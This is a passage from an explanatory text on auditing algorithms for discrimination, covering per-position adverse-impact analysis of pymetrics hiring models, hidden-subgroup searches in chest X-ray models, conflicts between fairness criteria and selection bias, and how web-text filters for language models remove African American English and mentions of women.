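| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 47 (5.32%) | 82 (10.62%) | 6 (0.80%) | 4 (0.46%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.74% | 25.87% | 1.56% | 0.82% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 18.53% | 30.70% | 2.03% | 1.09% |

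In the pooled data, every group comfortably passes the four-fifths rule, which agrees with an earlier analysis by pymetrics' own researchers. But more than a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact on Black applicants.

The figures of 25.87% and 14.74%, which are often misread, are shares of applications, although Stanford HAI presents them as shares of applicants. They also include applications that the software recommended. If applications from every group had passed at the highest group's rate for these positions, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants (about 7% of that group's applications) and 29,320 more from Asian applicants (about 4%) would have passed.

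Chance is unlikely to explain the adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 positions. Hispanic applicants submitted nearly as many applications, and the researchers tested a similar number of positions for them, but found adverse impact in only six. Without the correction for multiple tests, the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants rises to 136.

Only four positions had adverse impact on White applicants, so large gaps in the opposite direction were rare. Pooling therefore seems to have hidden the problem mainly by combining a minority of positions that had large gaps with many that had small ones. This differs from the warehouse and finance example, where two equally large gaps cancel out.

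Grouping positions by occupation was still too coarse to show adverse impact in individual positions. In computer and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the cut-off, but eight of the 48 positions tested had adverse impact on these applicants.

Testing each position separately leaves fewer applicants in each comparison. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, and Bommasani and colleagues tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported theirs. For Black applicants, this excluded more than half of the 1,746 positions. The study therefore probably undercounts affected applications. Its percentages could be too high or too low, depending on how people who did not report their race fared.

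US guidelines on employee selection treat each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues call the pooled analysis an improper, or at least incomplete, reading of them. They want regulators and auditors to report results for each position. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring software, may encourage pooling instead, because the city's example calculation appears to merge data from different positions and employers.

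### Why a model can pass the test and fail in use

A selection rate depends on who applies as well as on the model. Suppose a model selects everyone who plays cautiously in one of the games. In the bias group, 50% of group A and 45% of group B play cautiously, so the ratio is 0.90 and the model passes. Among the applicants for one job, however, 60% of group A and 42% of group B play cautiously, so the ratio falls to 0.70 even though the model has not changed.

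The study's data are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. Companies used only 555 models for the 1,746 positions, and 42 of those models served more than one company, so a single test before release often had to cover several sets of applicants. Some models may also have passed only narrowly, and clients could choose different thresholds.

Checks on real applicants are meant to catch such failures. The company told the 2021 auditors that it withdrew and replaced any deployed model that failed, but Bommasani and colleagues do not report how often it did so.

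It is also unclear why the models favoured some groups. The models weren't given names, ages or races, so the way people played must have differed between racial groups in ways that affected their scores. Interviewed in *Q&A* (Smith, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and she noted that risk looks different to someone living in poverty. She also pointed out that the models imitate each firm's current employees, who may not be very diverse. But she stressed that the study has no causal evidence.

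The researchers also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they cannot say whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well, or whether any employer broke the law. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

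### Following one person across employers

Even testing every position can miss a harm that appears only when the same person applies for several jobs. Among people who applied to four positions, pymetrics' models rejected 10% from all four. On average, the models rejected about 42% of applications. If decisions were independent and every position had that rejection rate, only about 3% of these applicants would be rejected from all four.

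Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate, and again found more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce. The same comparison showed no such excess in an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies.

One likely reason some people were rejected everywhere they applied is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, so different employers were judging the same performance. Some of these applicants may also have been poorly suited to all the jobs they chose. When the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, each applicant was recommended by at least 52 models, so whether someone was rejected everywhere depended partly on where they applied.

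### Combinations of attributes

Pooling people can hide a gap in the same way as pooling jobs. Suppose 100 people from each of four intersectional groups apply for a job:

| Selected | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Group B | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Both groups | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model can select women and men at equal rates, and groups A and B at equal rates, yet select women from group A and men from group B less than half as often as men from group A and women from group B. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) calls this *fairness gerrymandering* and shows that a model can satisfy a fairness metric for each attribute separately while badly violating it for combinations of attributes.

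The pymetrics data show how different the results for combinations can look:

| Group | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 17 (1.75%) | 0.56% |
| Black applicants | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Black men | 71 (9.67%) | 35.43% |
| Black women | 56 (8.48%) | 43.84% |

A tester who compared only men and women would find little cause for concern, although almost 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. Part of the increase from 26% may come from the method, which compares each intersectional group with the highest of eight rates instead of four. The highest rate tends to be higher when there are more rates to choose from.

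Wilson and colleagues report that the company was interested in testing intersectional groups, but the relevant US agencies did not recognise them. The parties worried that choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations could lead to a legal dispute.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With ten yes-or-no attributes, each of which a group definition can require, exclude or ignore, there are 59,048 possible groups. Kearns and colleagues instead use a learning algorithm to search for the group with the largest value of

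share of people in the group × |group's selection rate − overall selection rate|

Multiplying each group's disadvantage by its share of applicants prevents the search from selecting tiny groups whose rates are mostly chance. But a 30-point disadvantage for 1% of applicants then counts no more than a one-point disadvantage for 30% of them. Finding the worst-treated group is computationally hard in general, so a practical search may find no disadvantaged group even when one exists.

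### Searching for groups that nobody recorded

All these methods need columns that define the groups, so they can miss a *hidden subgroup*, a set of cases on which a model does worse but which no recorded group label identifies. Suppose a model misreads 40% of X-rays that show a pacemaker and 10% of all others. If 10% of older patients and 1% of younger ones have pacemakers, the error rates by age are 13% and 10.3%. A comparison by age shows this 2.7-point gap but not the 30-point gap between X-rays with and without a pacemaker.

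Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested an automatic search for such groups. They used 223,228 chest X-rays from CheXpertPlus, a public dataset with unusually detailed records about patients and images, and trained a network to detect an enlarged heart on 80% of them. They then searched for hidden subgroups with a simplified version of a method called DOMINO:

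1. A general image model, CLIP, converts each X-ray in a validation set of 22,263 images into a list of visual features.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the images into types with similar features and similar predictions from the network under test.
3. The algorithm assigns each of 22,281 separate test images to one of these types.
4. The tester measures performance for each type, compares it with that on all other test images, and corrects for multiple tests.
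5. The tester checks which recorded attributes, such as age or camera position, are unusually common in each type.

In the second step, the algorithm judges how well an image fits a type by

P(type) × P(features ∣ type) × P(prediction ∣ type)^γ

A larger γ gives the network's prediction more influence over the grouping. The search doesn't use outcome labels, so a hospital could run it on new, unlabelled images but would still need labels to measure errors.

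The algorithm found 15 groups, each with 223 to 4,354 test images. Bissoto and colleagues compared them with 17 groups defined by recorded attributes.

| | Recorded groups | Discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80–0.94 | 0.61–0.92 |
| True positive rate | 0.39–0.60 | 0.10–0.98 |
| Groups with significantly different accuracy | 8 of 17 | 11 of 15 |
| Groups with a significantly different true positive rate | 6 of 17 | 7 of 15 |

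The discovered groups differed more from one another, and most were associated with how the image was taken: whether it was from the front or the side, which direction the X-rays passed through the body, and whether tubes or other devices were in view. Sex and race mattered less. The recorded attributes were still useful because they showed that the network found 60% of the enlarged hearts in Black patients, against 47% overall, but also raised more false alarms for them.

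### How much of the difference is real

Some of the larger gaps probably come from the method. The algorithm uses the network's predictions to form the groups, so it can gather images that the network classified as positive into one group. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the network classified almost every image as positive, so its true and false positive rates were both about 98%. Accuracy in such a group is roughly the share of patients who have the condition, here about 61%. Sorting any model's cases by its decisions would produce equally extreme rates.

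Bissoto and colleagues correctly argue that the share of ill patients in each group cannot explain the differences in true positive rates, but grouping by prediction can explain them. The three groups with the lowest accuracy all contained unusually many positive predictions. A stricter check would test whether the condition was equally common in each group and in other images with similar scores.

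A group's description may also fail to identify the patients a network misses. In one group, which contained many men and people with a high body-mass index, the network found only 10% of enlarged hearts. The researchers suggest that doctors review such patients themselves. But the network found enlarged hearts at a normal rate among men as a whole (48%) and severely obese patients (47%). Several other groups had no clear description.

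To test whether the search can find real groups, Bissoto and colleagues planted two marks in the X-rays, a bright vertical line and a hospital tag, and made both more common in images of enlarged hearts. Without any record of the marks, the search separated images with neither, either or both. A comparison based on only one mark missed much larger gaps caused by the other. This shows that the method works when the cause is strong and visible, but most real cases are harder.

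To look for practical benefits, they also retrained the network to do better on one poorly performing group in which pacemakers were common. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for ill and healthy patients) on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so the gain may be due to chance.

The groups also depend on the image model used to find them. With a version of CLIP trained on biomedical data, the gaps were about as large, but the search found groups linked to lung disease and old age and no longer found one linked to body-mass index. A tester should therefore treat discovered groups as leads to investigate, and try more than one image model.

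### Confirming a group on fresh data

An automatic search that examines many possible groups and reports the worst is very likely to find chance patterns. Suppose a model makes errors on 20% of cases, entirely at random. If a tester examines 1,000 groups of 50 people, the worst group will typically have about 20 errors, a rate of 40%. The tester could easily find something these 50 people have in common and write a convincing account of why the model fails them.

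The tester can check for this mistake with new data. Among 200 new people who fit the same group definition, the model should make about 40 errors if the original gap was due to chance, and about 80 if the group's true error rate is 40%. This works only if the tester fixes the definition before seeing the new results, because a gap found by adjusting the definition could again be due to chance.

A tester with a single audit set can split it at random, search for disparities in one part and confirm them in the other. Testing only a few groups in the second part also keeps the correction for multiple tests small. Bissoto and colleagues, for example, formed their groups on the validation images and measured them on the test images. Their results show that the patterns recur within CheXpertPlus, but checking whether they occur elsewhere would require X-rays from another hospital.

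Neither kind of confirmation can reveal a group that a quality filter has removed from all the data, as the face detector did in the earlier example, so the tester should also run the search on the raw images.

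## Deciding what a measured difference means

Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 90% in one group and 69% in another, measured on a representative audit set with correct labels and enough people in each group to rule out chance. This gap can arise even if the model treats everyone with the same risk identically. A model that treats people unequally can also have equal rates. To interpret either result, a tester needs to know how the groups differ and how people came to be in the data.

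### Why the fairness criteria conflict

A group's base rate limits which combinations of precision, true positive rate and false positive rate are possible. Chouldechova derives the relationship, in which b is the base rate:

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

The formula comes from counting correct and wrong selections. Out of n people, the model correctly selects b × n × the true positive rate. For each correct selection, it makes (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. The false positive rate is the number of wrong selections divided by (1 − b) × n, the number of people the model could wrongly select.

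In the first loan example, 50% of group A and 30% of group B are creditworthy. If the lender improves its model until group B matches group A's precision and true positive rate, both 90%, the false positive rate is 10% in group A and 4.3% in group B. If the lender instead gives both groups a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, precision is 90% in group A and 79% in group B. The lender can equalise precision, true positive rate and false positive rate only if the base rates are equal or the model never approves an applicant who is not creditworthy.

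Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar theorem about scores. As Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) summarise it in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, except in trivial cases, scores that are calibrated in each group cannot also have both the same average among the two groups' positives and the same average among their negatives.

This arithmetic explains much of the dispute about COMPAS, in which ProPublica and its critics both reported correct figures. The positive result here is a high-risk rating. In the Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were recorded as reoffending, and COMPAS had roughly equal precision for both groups at the usual cut-offs. If the true positive rates had also been equal, the difference in base rates alone would have made the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. It was nearly twice as high in ProPublica's analysis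 because the true positive rate was also higher for Black defendants.

The unequal error rates still matter to the people affected. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives high-risk defendants a longer sentence. If the rule adds two years, and the false positive rate is 40% in one group and 20% in the other, people who would not have reoffended serve an average of 0.8 extra years in the first group and 0.4 in the second.

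### Unequal error rates with equal treatment

Suppose a hospital uses a model to choose patients for a follow-up test. The patients belong to two groups, A and B, of 1,000 each. Given their records, each patient has either a 10% or a 90% risk of a disease. Half of group A and 20% of group B are at 90% risk. The model estimates every patient's risk perfectly and flags everyone at 90%.

| | Group A | Group B |
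|---|---|---|
| High risk, all flagged | 500 (450 ill) | 200 (180 ill) |
| Low risk, none flagged | 500 (50 ill) | 800 (80 ill) |
| True positive rate | 450/500 = 90% | 180/260 = 69% |
| False positive rate | 50/500 = 10% | 20/740 = 3% |
| Precision | 450/500 = 90% | 180/200 = 90% |

The true positive rate is lower in group B because more of its ill patients are in the low-risk category, where the model cannot distinguish them from healthy patients. Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*. An error rate averages over people close to the threshold and far from it, so it depends on a group's mix of risks and not only on how the model treats people at each level of risk.

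The tester can check this by reweighting group B to match group A's mix. Each high-risk patient in group B counts as 2.5 people and each low-risk patient as 0.625, which gives 500 of each. The model flags 450 of the 500 ill patients in the weighted group, so its true positive rate there is 90% and the gap disappears.

The hospital could close the gap by also flagging 540 of group B's 800 low-risk patients at random. This would find 54 more ill patients but send 486 healthy ones for a test. Group A patients with the same 10% risk would not be tested. Corbett-Davies and Goel object to equalising error rates for this reason. They generally prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone.

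The gap is still harmful, because the model misses 31% of ill patients in group B and 10% in group A. The hospital might be able to help group B by collecting information, such as blood test results, that separates ill from healthy patients in the low-risk category.

### Equal error rates with unequal treatment

Now suppose the model flags all of group B's high-risk patients but only 385 of the 500 in group A. The true positive rate is about 69% in both groups, so the model satisfies equal opportunity. Yet 115 patients in group A with a 90% risk don't get a test that every patient in group B with the same risk gets.

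Good calibration can also hide discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example based on *redlining*, the practice of denying loans to people in minority neighbourhoods. Suppose half of each group's applicants in a district would repay, and their incomes would show which half. A bank that ignores income gives everyone there a score of 0.5 and refuses them all. The scores are calibrated for both groups. But if most people in the district belong to group B, the bank turns away many creditworthy members of that group whom it could have identified by their incomes.

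The same statistics can be consistent with discrimination in opposite directions. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes two imaginary cases in which police search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, and find contraband in 39% of the searches of red drivers and 44% of the searches of blue drivers. Judging by these figures, the police seem too quick to search red drivers.

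In the first case, the police are harder on red drivers. They search red drivers who have at least a 30% chance of carrying contraband, but search blue drivers only if the chance is at least 35%. In the second case, the thresholds are 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue ones, so the police are harder on blue drivers. The figures come out the same because the blue drivers' risks are more spread out, which makes the guilty easier to tell from the innocent. Simoiu and colleagues also analysed 4.5 million real traffic stops in North Carolina and found that differences in the mix of risks could make a comparison of search success rates misleading there too.

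### Four ways in which groups can differ

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows when a tester should expect a performance gap between groups even from the best possible predictor, which outputs the exact probability of the outcome given its inputs. Poor training cannot be the cause of a gap in this predictor's performance.

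Each way in which groups can differ has its own causal diagram. The diagrams link group membership to the features or the outcome through unrecorded factors that vary between groups, such as living conditions, rather than treating membership itself as a cause. In the first two diagrams, the features influence the outcome, as smoking influences lung disease. In the other two, the outcome influences the features, as pneumonia changes an X-ray.

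- *Covariate shift*: the groups have different features, but people with the same features have the same risk. For example, one group smokes more, and smoking is equally harmful in both.
- *Outcome shift*: the groups have the same mix of features, but the same features mean a different risk. For example, one group breathes dirtier air, which nobody has recorded.
- *Label shift*: the disease is more common in one group, but ill patients look alike in both, and so do healthy ones.
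- *Presentation shift*: the disease is equally common in both groups but causes different symptoms.

Real groups can differ in several of these ways at once. The table shows what to expect from the best predictor in the simple cases.

| Difference between groups | Does the same score mean the same risk? | Are true and false positive rates equal? | What can the tester match to explain a gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
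| Covariate shift | Yes | Not in general | Features or scores |
| Outcome shift | If the model uses group membership | Not in general | Scores, if the model uses group membership |
| Label shift | If the model uses group membership | If the model does not use group membership | Outcome labels if it does not, scores if it does |
| Presentation shift | If the model uses group membership | Not in general | Scores, if the model uses group membership |

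Corbett-Davies and Goel give a real example of the same score corresponding to different risks. The COMPAS recidivism score does not take sex into account, and women with a score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, compared with more than 60% for men. A court that applies one threshold to these scores is therefore stricter with women than with men of the same risk.

Label shift can make the criteria conflict sharply. Suppose a blood test is positive for 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people in both groups, and half of group A but a tenth of group B is ill. If the groups are equally large and the model is not given group membership, it flags everyone who tests positive. The true positive rate is then 80% and the false positive rate 10% in both groups, but people who test positive have an 89% chance of being ill in group A and a 47% chance in group B.

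If the hospital adds group membership to the model and keeps a threshold of 50%, the model flags the same people in group A but nobody in group B. Its risk estimates become more accurate, and the gap in true positive rates grows from zero to 80 percentage points.

### Weighted comparisons

Pfohl and colleagues turn the reweighting in the hospital example into a general test. The tester first chooses a control variable V, such as the features, the outcome label or the score. To examine group B, the tester gives everyone in the audit set a weight proportional to P(group B ∣ V), which makes the whole population resemble group B on that variable. The test statistic is

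T = performance in group B − performance in the weighted population

In the hospital example, 200 of the 700 high-risk patients and 800 of the 1,300 low-risk patients belong to group B, so the weights are 0.29 and 0.62. The weighted true positive rate is 69%, the same as group B's own, and T is zero. These weights never exceed 1, whereas weighting by 1/P(group B ∣ V) to make group B resemble the population can give a few unusual people very large influence.

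If T differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the control variable does not account for the whole difference. This is a *conditional independence test*, and what it tests depends on the control variable. Controlling for the score tests whether people with the same score have the same risk in each group. Controlling for the features, when the model uses no others, tests whether group membership helps predict the outcome beyond what those features predict.

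A model can do badly on group B even when T is zero. Suppose the training data contained few people over 70, the model does badly on them, and group B has more of them. After matching on age, group B fares no worse than other people of the same age, so T is zero. Collecting more data on older people might still fix the problem. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend reporting weighted results alongside the ordinary rates.

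Matching on features is also uninformative when the features reveal group membership almost perfectly, as X-rays can reveal race. The weights are then close to 1 for members of the group and close to 0 for everyone else, so the tester is comparing the group with itself.

Pfohl and colleagues checked their theory on simulated data, training models on 50,000 records and testing them on 20,000. The results generally matched the theory. Adding group membership improved the models' predictions in every setting except covariate shift and the case where the features already revealed the group.

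They then used Californian census records from 2013 to 2018 for two tasks. In the first, models predicted whether workers earned over $50,000, which 50% of White and 20% of Hispanic workers did. In the second, models predicted whether people on low incomes had public health insurance, which 51% of Black and 29% of Asian people did.

| | Income | Public insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of adding race and ethnicity | Minor | Improved predictions for nearly all groups |
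| Do the features explain differences in performance? | To a greater degree | Not in general |
| Did the same score mean different risks when the model ignored race? | For the smallest group | For nearly all groups |

The income task is closer to covariate shift. In the insurance task, the groups differ in something the recorded features do not capture, and a tester should find out what it is before blaming the model or the people.

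The smallest group in the income task combined Native American and Pacific Islander people and had 8,910 of the roughly 950,000 records. Adding race to a shared model did not correct this group's scores, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have fitted this group poorly because the group had so few records.

### When entry into the data depends on the outcome

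All of this assumes that the data represent the people the model is for. *Selection bias* can make both ordinary and weighted comparisons misleading.

Suppose a clinic runs a study to develop a screening model. It invites 1,000 people from each group, all with the same age and medical history, and half of them in each group have a disease. Of the healthy people, 80% take part. Only 50% of the ill people in group A come, and only 25% of those in group B, perhaps because they live further away. (Pfohl and colleagues use these participation rates in one of their simulations.)

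| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people in the study | 250 of 500 | 125 of 500 |
| Healthy people in the study | 400 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| Share of participants who are ill | 38% | 24% |
| True share | 50% | 50% |

A model given each person's group learns a risk of 38% for group A and 24% for group B. If the clinic flags everyone above 30%, it flags all of group A and none of group B, although their true risks are equal. The scores would be perfectly calibrated on an audit set from the same study. Matching people on age and medical history wouldn't reveal the error either, because the matched participants from group B are ill less often in the study.

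Whether the scores remain usable depends on what determined who entered the data. Pfohl and colleagues derive these results for the best predictor that uses both features and group membership:

- If entry depends only on features, group membership or both, the scores remain calibrated for the full population.
- If entry depends only on the outcome, the scores are wrong, but the same score still means the same risk in each group.
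- If entry depends on the outcome together with features or group membership, neither is guaranteed.

Even when the scores remain calibrated, the true positive rate in the data can differ from that in the full population, because the data may contain a different mix of risks.

If the clinic knew the participation rates, it could correct the figures by counting each ill participant as two people in group A and four in group B, and each healthy participant as 1.25 people. This restores 500 ill and 500 healthy people in each group. But the study's records do not contain those rates. The clinic would have to learn them from elsewhere, for example by following up a random sample of people who declined, or assume a range and report how the results change. (With selective labels, by contrast, the people are in the data but their outcomes are missing.)

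### Explaining gaps in X-rays and mortgages

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) raised the concern that X-ray models too often label ill patients from under-served groups as healthy. Glocker and colleagues re-examined this using the same data and models. Among patients with a disease at a Boston hospital, their model wrongly reported "no finding" for 25% of Black patients and 19% of White patients.

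They then resampled the test images so that the racial groups were equally large and had similar ages and rates of disease. The error rates became 21% and 20%. Models trained on another hospital's patients also produced much the same gaps on the original images, which suggests that the gaps came from the mix of patients in the test set and not from bias learned in training.

Some gaps remained after resampling. Before resampling, the model detected fluid around the lungs in 79% of Black patients and 84% of White patients who had it. After resampling, the figures were 80% and 85%. Even for "no finding", the error rate for the hospital's actual Black patients was 25%, so the hospital may still need to change the threshold or improve the model.

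A similar adjustment narrows the racial gap in human decisions about mortgages. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, studied confidential US records from 2018 and 2019. Lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants. Controlling for credit score, debts, loan size relative to the home's value, other risk factors and the recommendations of race-blind underwriting software reduced the gap to two percentage points.

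They argue that even this remainder partly reflects risks that their data do not record, such as an applicant's savings. The lenders that were most lenient with White applicants had almost no unexplained gap, and the strictest had the largest. One would expect this pattern if strict lenders also cared more about the unrecorded risks.

Bhutta and colleagues also used a separate mortgage database to check whether lenders had discouraged minority customers from applying. They found no clear evidence of this, but they found signs that minority borrowers received worse service.

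### Whether adjustment isolates discrimination or hides it

Bhutta and colleagues define discrimination as treating applicants with the same risk factors differently because of race. By that definition, lenders' decisions explain little of the gap, and stricter enforcement of fair-lending law would do little to close it. Corbett-Davies and Goel take a similar view of risk scores. They accept that past discrimination contributes to differences in reoffending, but think it misleading to call an algorithm unfair for measuring those differences accurately.

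Critics reply that the risk factors may result from discrimination, so adjusting for them could remove part of what the tester is trying to measure. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) distinguishes *direct* discrimination, which is based on group membership itself, from *systemic* discrimination, which arises through characteristics that other decisions have shaped. Together, these make up total discrimination, the gap between equally qualified people in different groups.

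They measured both by asking hiring managers to rate three sets of résumés:

- Set 1 had White-sounding names and the work experience typical of White applicants.
- Set 2 had Black-sounding names and the same experience as set 1.
- Set 3 had Black-sounding names and the lesser experience that Black applicants would have after the discrimination an earlier study had found in entry-level hiring.

Managers rated set 3 lower than set 1 by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference between sets 1 and 2 was small and not statistically significant, so nearly all the disadvantage came from work experience. The managers rated set 3 lower even though the researchers had told them how the difference in experience arose. A tester who only swapped names, or compared only applicants with equal experience, would have found almost no difference.

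Bhutta and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that differences in applicants' risk come partly from discrimination elsewhere, such as in the labour market. They leave such causes outside their study. The two sides therefore disagree less about the numbers than about what a lender or employer is responsible for. A lender that refuses someone who probably can't repay passes on the effects of earlier discrimination, even though it isn't treating that person differently because of race.

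Bohren and colleagues conclude that testers must state what they mean by "equally qualified". The *Griggs* case shows that this definition can determine whether a test finds a gap. Suppose a company promotes everyone with a school diploma and no one else, although the diploma has nothing to do with the job. Of 100 people in each group who could do the job, 80 in group A and 40 in group B have a diploma. There is no gap among people with the same education, but among people with the same ability the promotion rate is 80% for group A and 40% for group B.

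In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) propose a compromise. The tester uses all available information to estimate how qualified or risky each person is, and adjusts for that estimate alone. In hiring, for example, a diploma counts only as far as it predicts job performance. Finally, the tester checks how strong an effect an unrecorded factor would need to overturn the result.

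A study of 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York compared people with the same estimated chance of carrying a weapon, and found that police searched Black and Hispanic people more often than White people. The difference was much larger than in a standard analysis that controlled for every recorded factor, so the extra controls had hidden part of the disparity.

This method suits a test for disparate impact, but it inherits any bias in the recorded outcomes used to estimate risk. It also cannot detect systemic discrimination that changes people's actual qualifications, such as unequal access to training. For that, the unadjusted gap is more informative. *Testing discrimination in practice* similarly notes that infra-marginality can be useful because it draws attention to why some people are so far from the threshold.

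### Questions to answer before reaching a verdict

A tester should answer these questions before calling a gap discriminatory or dismissing it. Most of them also apply when the measured rates are equal.

1. Could chance or wrong outcome labels have produced the result?
2. How did people enter the data? If entry may have depended on both the outcome and the group, what participation rates is the tester assuming, and would other plausible rates change the conclusion?
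3. Does the same score mean the same risk in each group? If not, a single threshold holds the groups to different standards.
4. Do people with the same risk get the same decision? Matching on risk can explain a gap, as in the first hospital example, or reveal unequal treatment behind equal rates, as in the second.
5. Did the developer ignore information that would identify more of the qualified or ill people in the worse-off group? The redlining bank's scores were calibrated even though it ignored incomes that would have shown who would repay.
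6. Which factors has the tester adjusted for, and does each one serve the decision's legitimate purpose? The report should give the gap before and after adjustment, so that readers who reject a factor can see how much depends on it.
7. Could earlier discrimination have shaped those factors, and is the organisation responsible for its effects? The data can help with the first part, but the second is a legal and moral judgement that the tester should state openly.

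## Testing language models trained on filtered text

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large collection of text, or *corpus*, most of it from the web. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. Nobody can read billions of web pages, so developers use automatic filters to select the ones the model will learn from. These filters remove some abuse, but they also remove writing by some groups more often than writing by others. A tester has to examine the finished model's answers to find out how it treats people.

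### How developers filter web text

Four kinds of filter are common:

- A *word blocklist* removes any text that contains a listed word, such as a slur or a sexual term.
- A *toxicity classifier* scores text for abuse, and the developer removes whatever scores above a threshold.
- A *quality classifier* learns to tell text that the developer considers good, such as Wikipedia articles, from random web pages. It then removes pages that look too unlike the good examples.
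- *Language identification* removes text that does not look like the language the developer wants.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports on English language models. Some developers ban whole websites, or keep only pages that Reddit users have linked to and upvoted. Recent reports tend to disclose less than older ones. The reports for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 do not describe any filtering of harmful content, and the one for Google's Gemma covers it in a short paragraph. Outside testers therefore often cannot know what a developer removed.

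The blocklist used for C4, a large web corpus, is the best-known example of a filter with side effects. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues found that it disproportionately removed text in African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar that many African Americans speak. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) reports that the blocklist reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8%. Documents that a classifier labelled as African American English fell from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%.

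### African American English in 12 corpora

Deas and colleagues searched 12 open corpora for African American English, using a classifier trained on tweets. The classifier detected the dialect in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents, depending on the corpus. In FineWeb-Edu, a strictly filtered collection of educational text that they used as a baseline, the share was 0.0009%, or about one document in 110,000.

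Even these figures may be too high. Three native speakers checked a sample of the C4 documents that the classifier had labelled as African American English. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents with a classifier probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms or contained the names of rap artists. The true share could still be higher if the classifier also missed many documents written in the dialect.

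Much of what remains is a poor guide to how people speak:

- The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a person at all, and others were companies' social media posts imitating the dialect.
- About 12% of the documents labelled as African American English in the filtered version of C4 overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics.
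- The annotators considered 28.9% of the texts they rated in that version inappropriate for a language model to generate, and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. These two figures are rough, because the annotators agreed little more than chance would produce on the first question and no more than chance on the second.

Deas and colleagues ran 16 automatic filters on equal numbers of web texts in African American English and in the mainstream English associated with White Americans. Thirteen of the filters, including those for language and toxicity, were more likely to remove the African American English texts. Two of the three exceptions were quality classifiers that used Wikipedia as an example of good writing. The texts were not translations of each other, so differences in topic or length may explain part of the result.

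Among texts in African American English, 11 of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of everyday conversation than tweets or song lyrics. But the web contains few such transcripts, so a developer who wants natural examples of the dialect probably has to look for new sources as well as change the filter.

### Which people the filters remove

Filters also change who is mentioned in a corpus. Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and matched the names in them to Wikidata, an online database. They sorted the people by gender and origin. "Post-colonial" here includes people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the share of each group's mentions that seven filters removed.

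| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist: Shutterstock | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Blocklist: Hatebase | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity: Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Toxicity: FastText | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Toxicity: profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality: Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
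| Quality: OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

For each blocklist and toxicity classifier, one of the two groups of women lost the largest share of mentions, although the differences for Perspective are tiny. This is partly because these filters target sexual content. Among the Western women whose mentions they removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor.

The quality filters removed far more text and affected men more than women. If the Shutterstock blocklist and the OpenWebText filter acted independently, a developer who used both would keep about 54% of the mentions of Western men and 64% of those of Western women. The effect of one filter is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a whole pipeline. Women made up only about a fifth of the mentions before any filtering, though this partly reflects whom Wikidata covers.

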